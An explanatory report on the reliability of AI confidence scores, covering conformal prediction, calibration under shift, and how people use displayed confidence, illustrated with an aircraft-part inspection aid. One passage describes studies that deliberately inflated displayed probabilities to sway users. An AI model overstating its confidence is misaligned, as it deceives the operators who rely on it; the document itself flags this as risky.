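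### Confidence scores also vary

A confidence score can change between runs for the same reasons that the answer can. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this change in token probabilities. They ran the same prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of processor. They compared the probabilities only up to the first point where the texts differed, so every comparison used the same preceding text.

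About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01 percentage points, but most of those belonged to tokens the model had almost no chance of choosing. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed much more, and around 1% of all probabilities changed by about 5 percentage points. Larger batches caused more variation, while the type of processor made little difference.

This pattern follows from softmax. With two possible tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If rounding changes the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 moves by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.001. Scores are least stable when the probability is near 0.50. If the department sends every summary that scores below 0.60 to an inspector, a summary that scores 0.61 on a quiet server might score 0.59 on a busy one.

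Agreement scores vary more because they depend on a small sample. Suppose the model would report a crack in 70% of all possible summaries of a part. In a random sample of ten summaries, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer will report a crack and a 15% chance that nine or ten will. Using 40 summaries instead of ten would halve the typical error but take four times as much computation.

A model's stated confidence in the same answer can also change between requests. When Damani and colleagues had their trained model reassess the same answer several times, its confidence usually varied little. Changing how the model is asked may matter more, but the evidence conflicts. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence scores from two prompt formats had a correlation of only 0.126. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found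 stated confidence fairly robust to prompt changes, though less so in models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since the study with the low correlation appears to have used small models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that chat models rate their own answers more confidently than identical answers attributed to the user in the prompt. A department should therefore keep the wording of its confidence request fixed and recheck calibration if anyone changes it.

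### Confidence in an agent's task

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces a result. Asking whether each step is correct doesn't help much, because there may be many good ways to complete a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines an agent's confidence at any point as the chance that the whole task will succeed, given what has happened so far.

Scores for single steps are difficult to combine into a score for the whole task. Suppose an agent that orders replacement parts takes ten steps, with a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent and any mistake makes the task fail, the task has a 60% chance of success (0.95¹⁰), although the average score is 0.95. If one step instead has a score of 0.30, the average is still 0.885. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the average with the last score and the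 lowest score. The lowest score would reveal the weak step, but it would also flag a mistake that the agent later corrected.

An early warning would help operators most, because they could still stop the agent, but early confidence scores are the least reliable. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. With all three ways of asking for the score, predictions were weak early on and improved sharply near the end. Rabanser and colleagues also found that most agents were overconfident when asked to rate their confidence after the task.

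Other signals may work better than the agent's own rating. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes training a separate model on the token probabilities from whole runs, so it can learn from how they change between steps. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared this approach with a single overall token probability, which was the weakest at separating successes from failures. Methods that used the model's internal numbers did best in all nine model and task combinations, but customers of commercial services generally cannot see those numbers.

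Counting agreement is harder for agents than for single answers. Ten runs of a long task cost ten times as much as one, and an agent that places orders could place the same order ten times unless the runs are simulated. Training a separate model requires records of many completed tasks with known outcomes, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* notes are slow and expensive to collect. A department with records of only a few dozen completed tasks could do little more than check whether the agent's average confidence is far above its success rate.

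## Error guarantees and how they fail when conditions change

Every confidence score described so far is an estimate that may be too high or too low by an unknown amount. Conformal prediction can use any of these scores, even a poor one, to produce outputs with an error rate that the user chooses in advance. To do this, the system outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one when a case is doubtful. Over many cases, the sets contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time.

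### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a version of the inspection aid names the type of damage as a crack, a scratch or a dent. Engineers have 999 photographs that the developer did not use in training, with an inspector's finding for each, and they accept a 10% error rate. The usual method, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. The engineers run the model on each photograph and calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. A score near 1 means that the model had almost ruled out the right label.
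2. They sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut. In general, for n cases and an accepted error rate α, the cut is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.
3. For each new photograph, the software works out the score that each label would have if it were right. It outputs every label whose score is no higher than the cut.

If the cut is 0.85, the software outputs every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.665 for "crack", 0.245 for "scratch" and 0.090 for "dent" gets the set "crack or scratch". A photograph with 0.97 for "crack" gets "crack" alone.

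*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains why this works by ranking the scores. Imagine adding the new photograph's score for its right label to the other 999. If nothing sets the new photograph apart, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest, and whenever it is, the right label is in the set:

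P(right answer in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The argument assumes only one thing about the data, that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Photographs drawn at random from the same month's work meet this condition, but photographs from a new camera do not. The developer must also keep the held-out cases out of training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the simplest justification, which assumes that the training data are independent of both the held-out cases and the new one.

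The method also works for numerical estimates. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies it to radiation doses in cancer treatment planning. If the inspection aid estimated the length of a crack, the engineers could use the size of its error as the score. If the 900th smallest error were 0.4 mm, the aid would report each length as its estimate plus or minus 0.4 mm.

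The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets. The two-label aid described earlier gave 600 photographs a confidence of 0.95 and labeled 540 of them correctly. It gave another 400 a confidence of 0.70 and labeled 240 correctly. At a 10% error rate, the cut is 0.70, so the 600 high-confidence photographs each get one label. The other 400 get "damage or no damage", which is always right but gives the technician no information. At a 5% error rate, the cut rises to 0.95 and all 1,000 photographs get both labels.

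### What the average hides

The 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 parts are titanium and the rest are steel. If the sets contain the right label for 865 of the 950 steel parts (91%) and 35 of the 50 titanium parts (70%), the aid meets its target with 900 of 1,000. But a technician who works only on titanium would get a set without the right label three times in ten.

The engineers can calculate a separate cut for titanium, but they have only 50 cases to base it on. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases, and an unlucky set gives a cut that is too low. Mouzouni (2026) calculates in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that with 50 held-out cases there is about an 11% chance that the true rate is below 85%. With 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between 88% and 92%.

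*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) treats the single cutoff as the simplest case of a more general method, which aims for guarantees that cover more than the overall average. But Mouzouni notes that no method can promise 90% for each case without further assumptions.

### Certifying a system from its answers alone

The procedure above uses the model's probabilities, which suppliers of language models often withhold. Mouzouni's method, dated February 2026 and revised in November, needs only the answers:

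1. The tester puts each of up to 500 questions with known answers to the system ten times.
2. The software groups answers that mean the same and ranks the groups from most to least common. It adds a last entry, "none of these".
3. For each question, the software records the rank of the first acceptable answer. If none of the ten answers is acceptable, it records the rank of "none of these".
4. The software finds the cut as before. If the cut is 2, every new question gets the top two entries on its own list.

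With probability at least 1 − α, the output then contains an acceptable answer or the warning "none of these". The table shows results for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with a target of 90%.

| Questions | Cut | Acceptable answer in the set | Set includes the warning | Acceptable answer, or a justified warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 95.6% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 1 | 97.6% | 0% | 97.6% |
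| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 2 | 83.8% | 88.6% | 98.0% |
| Film recommendations (BigBench) | 2 | 79.2% | 89.6% | 97.6% |

The method met its target on all four, but on the last two it did so by attaching the warning to almost every output. Suppose the cut is 2, so the output contains the top two entries on the list. If seven of the ten answers are B and three are C, the output is "B or C", with no warning. If all ten are B, the second entry is "none of these", so the warning appears even though the answers were unanimous. An operator who saw the warning this often would learn to ignore it. Mouzouni acknowledges that the guarantee provides little information about individual questions in this situation.

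The method also gives each system a reliability level for each kind of question, based on the n questions used to find the cut. The level is the number of those questions whose most common answer was acceptable, divided by n + 1. Across five models and five sets of questions, it ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%. The level is close to ordinary accuracy, which a tester could measure without conformal prediction. GPT-4.1's level of 94.6% on school mathematics, for example, corresponds to acceptable answers on 474 of 500 questions. The level applies to the most common of ten answers, so a department that asks only once should expect slightly lower reliability. On 500 other mathematics questions kept for testing, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 95.6% of the time and its first answer 93.6%.

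The highest level, 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on common misconceptions, is the least trustworthy, because GPT-4.1 itself graded the answers without seeing reference answers. When it graded its own answers on other question sets, it accepted between 77% and 94% of the wrong ones. The experiments also covered only single questions, although the paper's title refers to agents. All the questions were public, so the models may have seen them in training. Mouzouni therefore advises users to calibrate on a few hundred questions from their own work.

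### How calibration decays

Guarantees and calibrated scores both depend on new cases resembling the old ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports an early large test of what happens when new cases differ. The researchers trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. The table shows the spread of expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted sets.

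| Images and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

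Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but much of its benefit disappeared as the distortion grew. Ensembles held up better, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain. On ad-click data, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

Inputs of a new kind caused more serious errors. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

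Those networks are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Hekler and colleagues found that under severe shifts, corrected scores could be less accurate than uncorrected ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on satellite images, found that temperature scaling barely changed one model's ECE under heavy cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. The engineers had fitted the temperature to clear images, which contained no information about the effects of cloud.

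Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on more realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners and different stains on tissue samples (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Models adapted from large pretrained ones had much better calibrated scores than models trained from scratch, and ensembles helped again. For single models, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images, here photographs of textures, to the set used to fit the correction. This presumably makes the correction lower the confidence scores for unusual images.

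For ensembles, correcting each network before averaging worked better under shift than averaging first, although averaging first is usually recommended for familiar data. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar images, so a department has to decide whether calibration matters more to it under shift or on familiar images.

A guarantee can also fail when the cases stay the same but the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, changing only the temperature applied to the logits and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used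 in calibration, but only 63.9% of the time on average when the settings differed.

In the three-label inspection aid, for example, "scratch" had a probability of 0.245 at a temperature of 1 and was in the set. At 0.5, its probability is 0.117, below the 0.15 that the cut requires, so the set shrinks to "crack". If the mark is a scratch, the set now omits the correct label, although neither the photograph nor the model has changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the effect varied widely, and that some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary. A department that cannot control the settings could calculate a cut for each likely combination and use the highest, though this would make the sets larger.

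### Reweighting the old cases

If only the mix of cases has changed, engineers can correct the cut without new inspections. Suppose titanium rises from 5% of parts to half. With the figures above, the share of sets that contain the right label falls from 90% to about 81%. To correct this, the engineers take two steps:

1. They give each held-out photograph a weight, which is the share of its metal among parts now divided by its share in the held-out set. Steel photographs get 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and titanium photographs get 0.5 / 0.05, or 10.
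2. They sort the scores as before, but add up weights instead of counting photographs. The new cut is the score at which the running total reaches about 90% of all the weight.

The 50 titanium photographs together now carry as much weight as all the steel ones, so the result is much less precise. The 999 photographs provide about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that reweighting requires the relation between inputs and correct answers to stay the same. Engineers must also know the weights or estimate them very accurately, which is easy when someone records the metal of each part but hard when the change is in the general look of the photographs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) adds that the old data must cover the new cases. Reweighting would not help if the held-out set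 contained no titanium.

### Adjusting the cut after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès propose a method that does not require anyone to know what has changed. Adaptive conformal inference keeps a working error rate, αₜ, and updates it after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the error rate the user wants, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. The software uses αₜ, the working rate, in place of α to find the cut for the next case. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With α = 0.1, each success raises the working rate by 0.0005, which makes the next sets slightly smaller, and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, which makes them larger. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the working rate settles where 10% of sets miss.

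They proved that after T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

The limit holds however the data change. With a starting rate of 0.1, it is 181/T after T cases, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. This is the worst case, and the method did far better in a test on stock prices. The researchers predicted the size of daily price movements for 12 stocks, and they show four on which a fixed cut clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method stayed close to 90%, with deviations no larger than chance would produce.

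The guarantee covers only the long-run average, and a system could meet it by alternating between sets that contain every label and sets that contain none. A larger γ makes the system adapt faster but also makes the size of the sets vary more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that much of their other theory requires a fixed model and fixed reference scores, even though a shift is a reason to update both. According to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), most methods of this kind still adapt slowly.

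The main obstacle for the inspection department is that the update needs the right answer after every case. A trader learns each day's price movement the next day, but the technician may never learn whether a part labelled "no damage" had a crack.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector works without the right answers, because it only checks whether a new photograph resembles the old ones. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) consider such a check essential for neural networks in aircraft. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, came from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops flight-control software.

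A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, far too many for most statistical tests. Engineers therefore reduce each photograph to a few measurements, such as average brightness, contrast and amount of texture. They can also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a photograph and then rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds a photograph accurately if it resembles the ones used in training, so a large error suggests that the photograph is unlike them.

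The engineers take these measurements on photographs from the range of conditions the aid is meant for, then set limits that, say, 99% of those photographs meet. In use, the software sends any photograph outside the limits to an inspector. At 1,000 photographs a day, these limits would cause about ten false alarms. Stricter limits would catch more unfamiliar photographs but also cause more false alarms.

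Cima and colleagues stress that such tests provide evidence, never a definite yes or no. If the measurements do not fit the old pattern, the photographs do not either. But the photographs can stop fitting the old pattern while the measurements still fit, because two photographs can have the same brightness and contrast and show different things. Automatic adjustment can also hide a problem. If the software brightens a dark photograph, its average brightness will look normal, but the detail lost in the dark will not return.

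Even a perfect detector would miss a change in the right answer. Suppose a manufacturer switches to a more brittle alloy. A faint line that used to be a harmless scratch is now usually a crack, but it looks exactly the same in a photograph, so the detector finds no change and the aid still labels it a scratch with its usual confidence. Reweighting fails for the same reason. The department can discover the change only by comparing the aid's labels with what inspectors find on the parts.

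### How many outcomes it takes to notice

Suppose labels with a confidence of about 0.95 used to be right 95% of the time and are now right 90% of the time. The errors have doubled, but a small sample might not show it. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall, the number of outcomes needed is approximately:

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

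With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.90, this is ((1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05)², or about 150. In 150 cases, the department would expect 7 or 8 errors before the change and 15 after it. If it raised the alarm at 13 errors, it would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect the fall about 75% of the time. At 12 errors, the figures would be 7% and 83%. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 820 outcomes.

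All the outcomes must come from labels with scores near 0.95. If inspectors check 50 random parts a day and 60% of them have such scores, the department collects 150 outcomes in five days. If it ran this test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Waiting for two alarms in a row before acting would make false alarms rarer, but the department would notice a real fall later.

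Outcomes often arrive late. If nobody examines a part closely until its next overhaul, 18 months after the photograph, the 150th outcome shows how the aid performed 18 months earlier. Meanwhile, the department has only indirect signs, such as the detector's alarms or the share of parts labelled "damage".

Reviewing only some cases can also distort the measured error rate, because people tend to review the doubtful ones. Suppose 600 parts have labels with scores near 0.95. Inspectors check all 100 parts that look doubtful and find 20 wrong labels. They also check a random 50 of the other 500 and find one. The raw error rate is 21 in 150, or 14%. But each of the 50 represents ten parts, so the estimate for all 600 is 20 + 10 = 30 errors, or 5%, which matches the scores.

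The correction works only because the inspectors chose the 50 at random. If they had checked only the doubtful parts, they could not have estimated the errors among the other 500. The estimate is less precise than one from 150 parts chosen at random from all 600, because one more error among the 50 would raise the estimate to 6.7%.

### After a model update

The cut, like the T used in temperature scaling, is valid for only one trained model, because an updated model assigns different probabilities to the same photograph. Mouzouni recommends running the updated system on the same labelled cases and calculating a new cut. The department should do the same after any change in temperature or number format.

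The stored photographs must still resemble the parts now coming in, and the developer must not have trained the update on those photographs. A model trained on them would assign unusually high probabilities to their correct labels, which would make the new cutoff too low. The sets for new parts would then miss the correct label more often than promised. The department must also restart the count of 150 outcomes.

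## What people do with a displayed confidence figure

Even a well-calibrated score is useful only if the technician reads it correctly and uses it to make a better decision. Most experiments on this have used online workers, students or members of the public, but one of the earliest used trained operators.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes a study of a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

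The task probably contributed to this result. A pilot who responds wrongly to icing can notice the mistake in how the aircraft flies and try something else, so a drop in the aid's confidence is a reason to watch more closely. With many other decisions, the operator has no chance to correct a mistake.

### When a good score cannot improve the decision

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions, and each time they could keep their own answer or use the AI's. Some saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

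When shown the scores, the workers chose the AI's answer much more often if its confidence was above 80%, whereas without them they relied on it about equally at every confidence level. But the scores did not significantly change the accuracy of the workers' final answers.

On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. When the AI's confidence was high, the workers had usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changed little. Relying on their own judgment when its confidence was low didn't help either, because their answers were still less accurate than the AI's.

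Seeing the AI's confidence score cannot help a person and the AI together be more accurate than the AI alone if the person has no information that the AI lacks. With two possible labels, the AI always chooses one to which it assigns a probability of at least 50%. If a calibrated score is 0.60, a person who overrules the label without further information will be right only 40% of the time. If all errors count equally, the person does best to accept every label, whatever the score.

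Suppose engineers have corrected the inspection aid's scores, so that 600 labels score 0.90 and 400 score 0.60. The aid alone is right on 780 of the 1,000 labels. The table shows what happens if the technician accepts the labels that score 0.90 and makes their own decision on the other 400.

| How the technician decides the 400 doubtful cases | Technician's accuracy on them | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|
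| Looks at the same photograph | 55% | 760 |
| Also knows the part's repair history | 75% | 840 |
| Examines the part by hand | 95% | 920 |

The scores are the same in all three rows. They help the technician decide where to look for more information, but the gain comes from that information.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI and telling those workers that they had done so. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI lost only one percentage point of accuracy without it. Each combination of conditions had only nine workers, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

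### Confident mistakes and corrected scores

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a much larger effect on accuracy. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered first, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice, which was right on half the puzzles.

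Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's advice on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Their accuracy rose by only 2 points on puzzles where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. They tended to reject correct advice that came with low confidence and accept wrong advice that came with high confidence.

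Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of advice calibrated and the second miscalibrated. By that standard, even a perfectly calibrated system gives miscalibrated advice whenever an answer it gave with 90% confidence is wrong. The 20-point gain is therefore better evidence of the value of discrimination than of calibration. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

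*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested calibration in the usual sense. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 workers acted as loan officers. Each worker saw 20 cases and learned each outcome. Isotonic regression reduced the forecasting model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but workers reported no more trust in the corrected model than in the original, and their decisions followed the two models' predictions about equally closely.

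People have a well-known tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher, so the researchers then exaggerated the corrected probabilities to compensate. Under the study's formula, a true 80% would appear on screen as about 94%. Workers' decisions followed the exaggerated figures significantly more closely than figures that had only been corrected.

However, the study measured how closely the workers' ratings correlated with the predictions, not whether they cancelled on the right days, so it doesn't show that the altered figures led to better decisions. The altered figures are also wrong as probabilities, and an operator who did read them literally would rely on the system too much. The study cites earlier work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that appeared more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. Overstating confidence may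 suit a task in which people trust good advice too little, but it would be risky in an aid for clearing aircraft parts.

### Learning what a score means

People may be able to learn from experience that a system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and said whether the AI was right. They learned the answer immediately and earned one cent for each correct response.

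The dots gave no help, because there were always equal numbers of each colour. The AI was right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four versions. The typical confidence figures in the table are calculated from the study's settings.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
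|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident versions of the AI as with the standard one. They at first accepted 62% of the overconfident version's wrong answers, but this fell to 19%.

The reversed version was much harder. Across the last 20 trials, 44% of participants had an accuracy of 60% or less, compared with under 15% in each of the other versions. On average, these participants ended up ignoring the scores, and most did not keep trusting high ones. The successful learners treated high scores as low and low scores as high.

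Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50%:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) minus the probability they had given it of being right.

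In the overconfident version, b started at about 0.62, so people treated a displayed 50% as a 65% chance of being right. If the AI was then wrong, the surprise was −0.65. At the average learning rate of 0.46 for wrong answers, b fell by 0.30, and people then treated the same display as a 58% chance. A right answer, with a learning rate of 0.29, would have raised the 65% only to 67%. After 50 trials, b had fallen to −1.9, and people treated a displayed 50% as a chance of about 13%.

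This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. Right and wrong answers had such different scores that a perfect observer could have told them apart 97% of the time. The inspection aid's scores overlap far more. Li and Steyvers also note that participants completed only one session and that learning would probably be harder with late or missing feedback.

### When feedback is rare or the system changes

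Suppose the inspection aid gives labels a score of 0.95 when only 90% of them are right. A technician who learned the outcome of 50 such labels would see five errors on average, instead of the two or three that the score implies. But the technician would still have a 25% chance of seeing three errors or fewer. The statistical test described earlier needs about 150 outcomes to detect this difference, and a technician working from memory is unlikely to detect it with fewer.

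Technicians who examine only the parts labelled "damage" rarely discover missed cracks, so they could also become justifiably sceptical of that label while trusting "no damage" too much. For these reasons, engineers should correct the scores before anyone sees them. Engineers can combine outcomes from every technician and make the correction once, whereas each new technician would have to learn it individually.

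Correcting inaccurate confidence scores can cause trouble if people are already adjusting for the error. A technician who has learned that 0.95 really means 0.90 may apply the same discount to a corrected 0.90 and treat it as 0.85. The technician's decisions could then get worse until they learn to take the new scores at face value.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied a similar problem that arises when an AI is updated. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing.

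After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version made errors only on objects the old version had also got wrong, and their results improved. For others, it made errors on objects the old version had judged correctly. These workers earned less than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

The payments show why. A worker who knew the old pattern perfectly would accept 80 of every 100 judgements and earn 320 cents. If the update moved all of Marvin's errors to objects that this worker trusted, the worker would still accept 80 judgements, but 15 would be wrong, and earnings would fall to 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. A worker who knew the new pattern perfectly would earn 340 cents, only 20 more than before the update.

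An update therefore does the most harm when it adds errors to cases that people have stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if it stays right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. By this standard, the inspection department can tolerate some new errors on wet parts if technicians always check those parts by hand, but a new error on dry steel might go unnoticed.

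The game had no confidence scores. Accurate scores might have reduced the disruption, because workers could have heeded a low score without knowing the new pattern of errors. That would have worked only if engineers had recalibrated the scores for the new version and the scores were low on the new errors.

### Fluent answers and explanations

Operators judge a language model's answer partly by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

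In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. They gave 27 students visual puzzles, each a pattern with one piece missing. The students first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either written text or a coloured map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI.

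The explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, rated from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

In a second experiment, the researchers split 100 students into five groups of 20 to compare kinds of support. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students working alone scored 24.6%, while those who saw the AI's answers with probabilities for every option scored 60.5%, the highest of any group. However, the groups with AI support did not differ significantly from each other.

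The researchers then applied a rule to the answers from the group shown probabilities. The rule used the AI's answer when the AI's two highest probabilities were far apart, and the student's answer otherwise. This raised accuracy to 69.5%, so the students had not fully used the information in the probabilities. The researchers worked out the rule from existing answers, so it might do less well with new people.

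The results were quite different when 80 students answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| Support shown | Students' accuracy | Wrong AI answers that students corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer with the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

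The AI's explanations helped here, probably because students could check a written argument against a written question. The AI's probabilities did not help, and it often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. Even the students with the best support left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The technician's summary is more like the visual puzzles, because it describes an image in words. A fluent sentence about "a shallow surface mark with no sign of cracking" might make the technician more confident without helping them check whether the description is right. If the summary pointed to a location on the part, the technician could at least look there.

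### Delegation and disagreement

Experts may use confidence scores differently from students. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 competitive matches. For some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the AI answers or give a new one.

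The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, better than always choosing the more accurate AI on each question (77.6%). Teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

Confidence scores had little to do with this success. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave. Among 682 revised answers where the team had a meaningful choice and at least one option was right, teams followed agreement between the two AIs in 55% of cases and their own knowledge in 34%. They relied on a confidence score in only about 2%, and Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence did not strongly predict switching.

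When teams did choose by confidence, they were right only slightly more than half the time, but they made only about 11 such decisions, too few to show much about how useful the scores could have been. The players still had good reason to be wary, because different developers had built the 16 AI systems, and a score from one did not mean the same as a score from another. In one example, an AI gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence, and its teammate gave the right one with 87%.

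Agreement influenced the teams more, and it sometimes misled them. In 31 cases, the team's first answer was wrong, one AI agreed with it, and the other AI had the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the team did not switch to the right answer. A technician who has decided that a mark is a scratch might also stop looking once the aid agrees.

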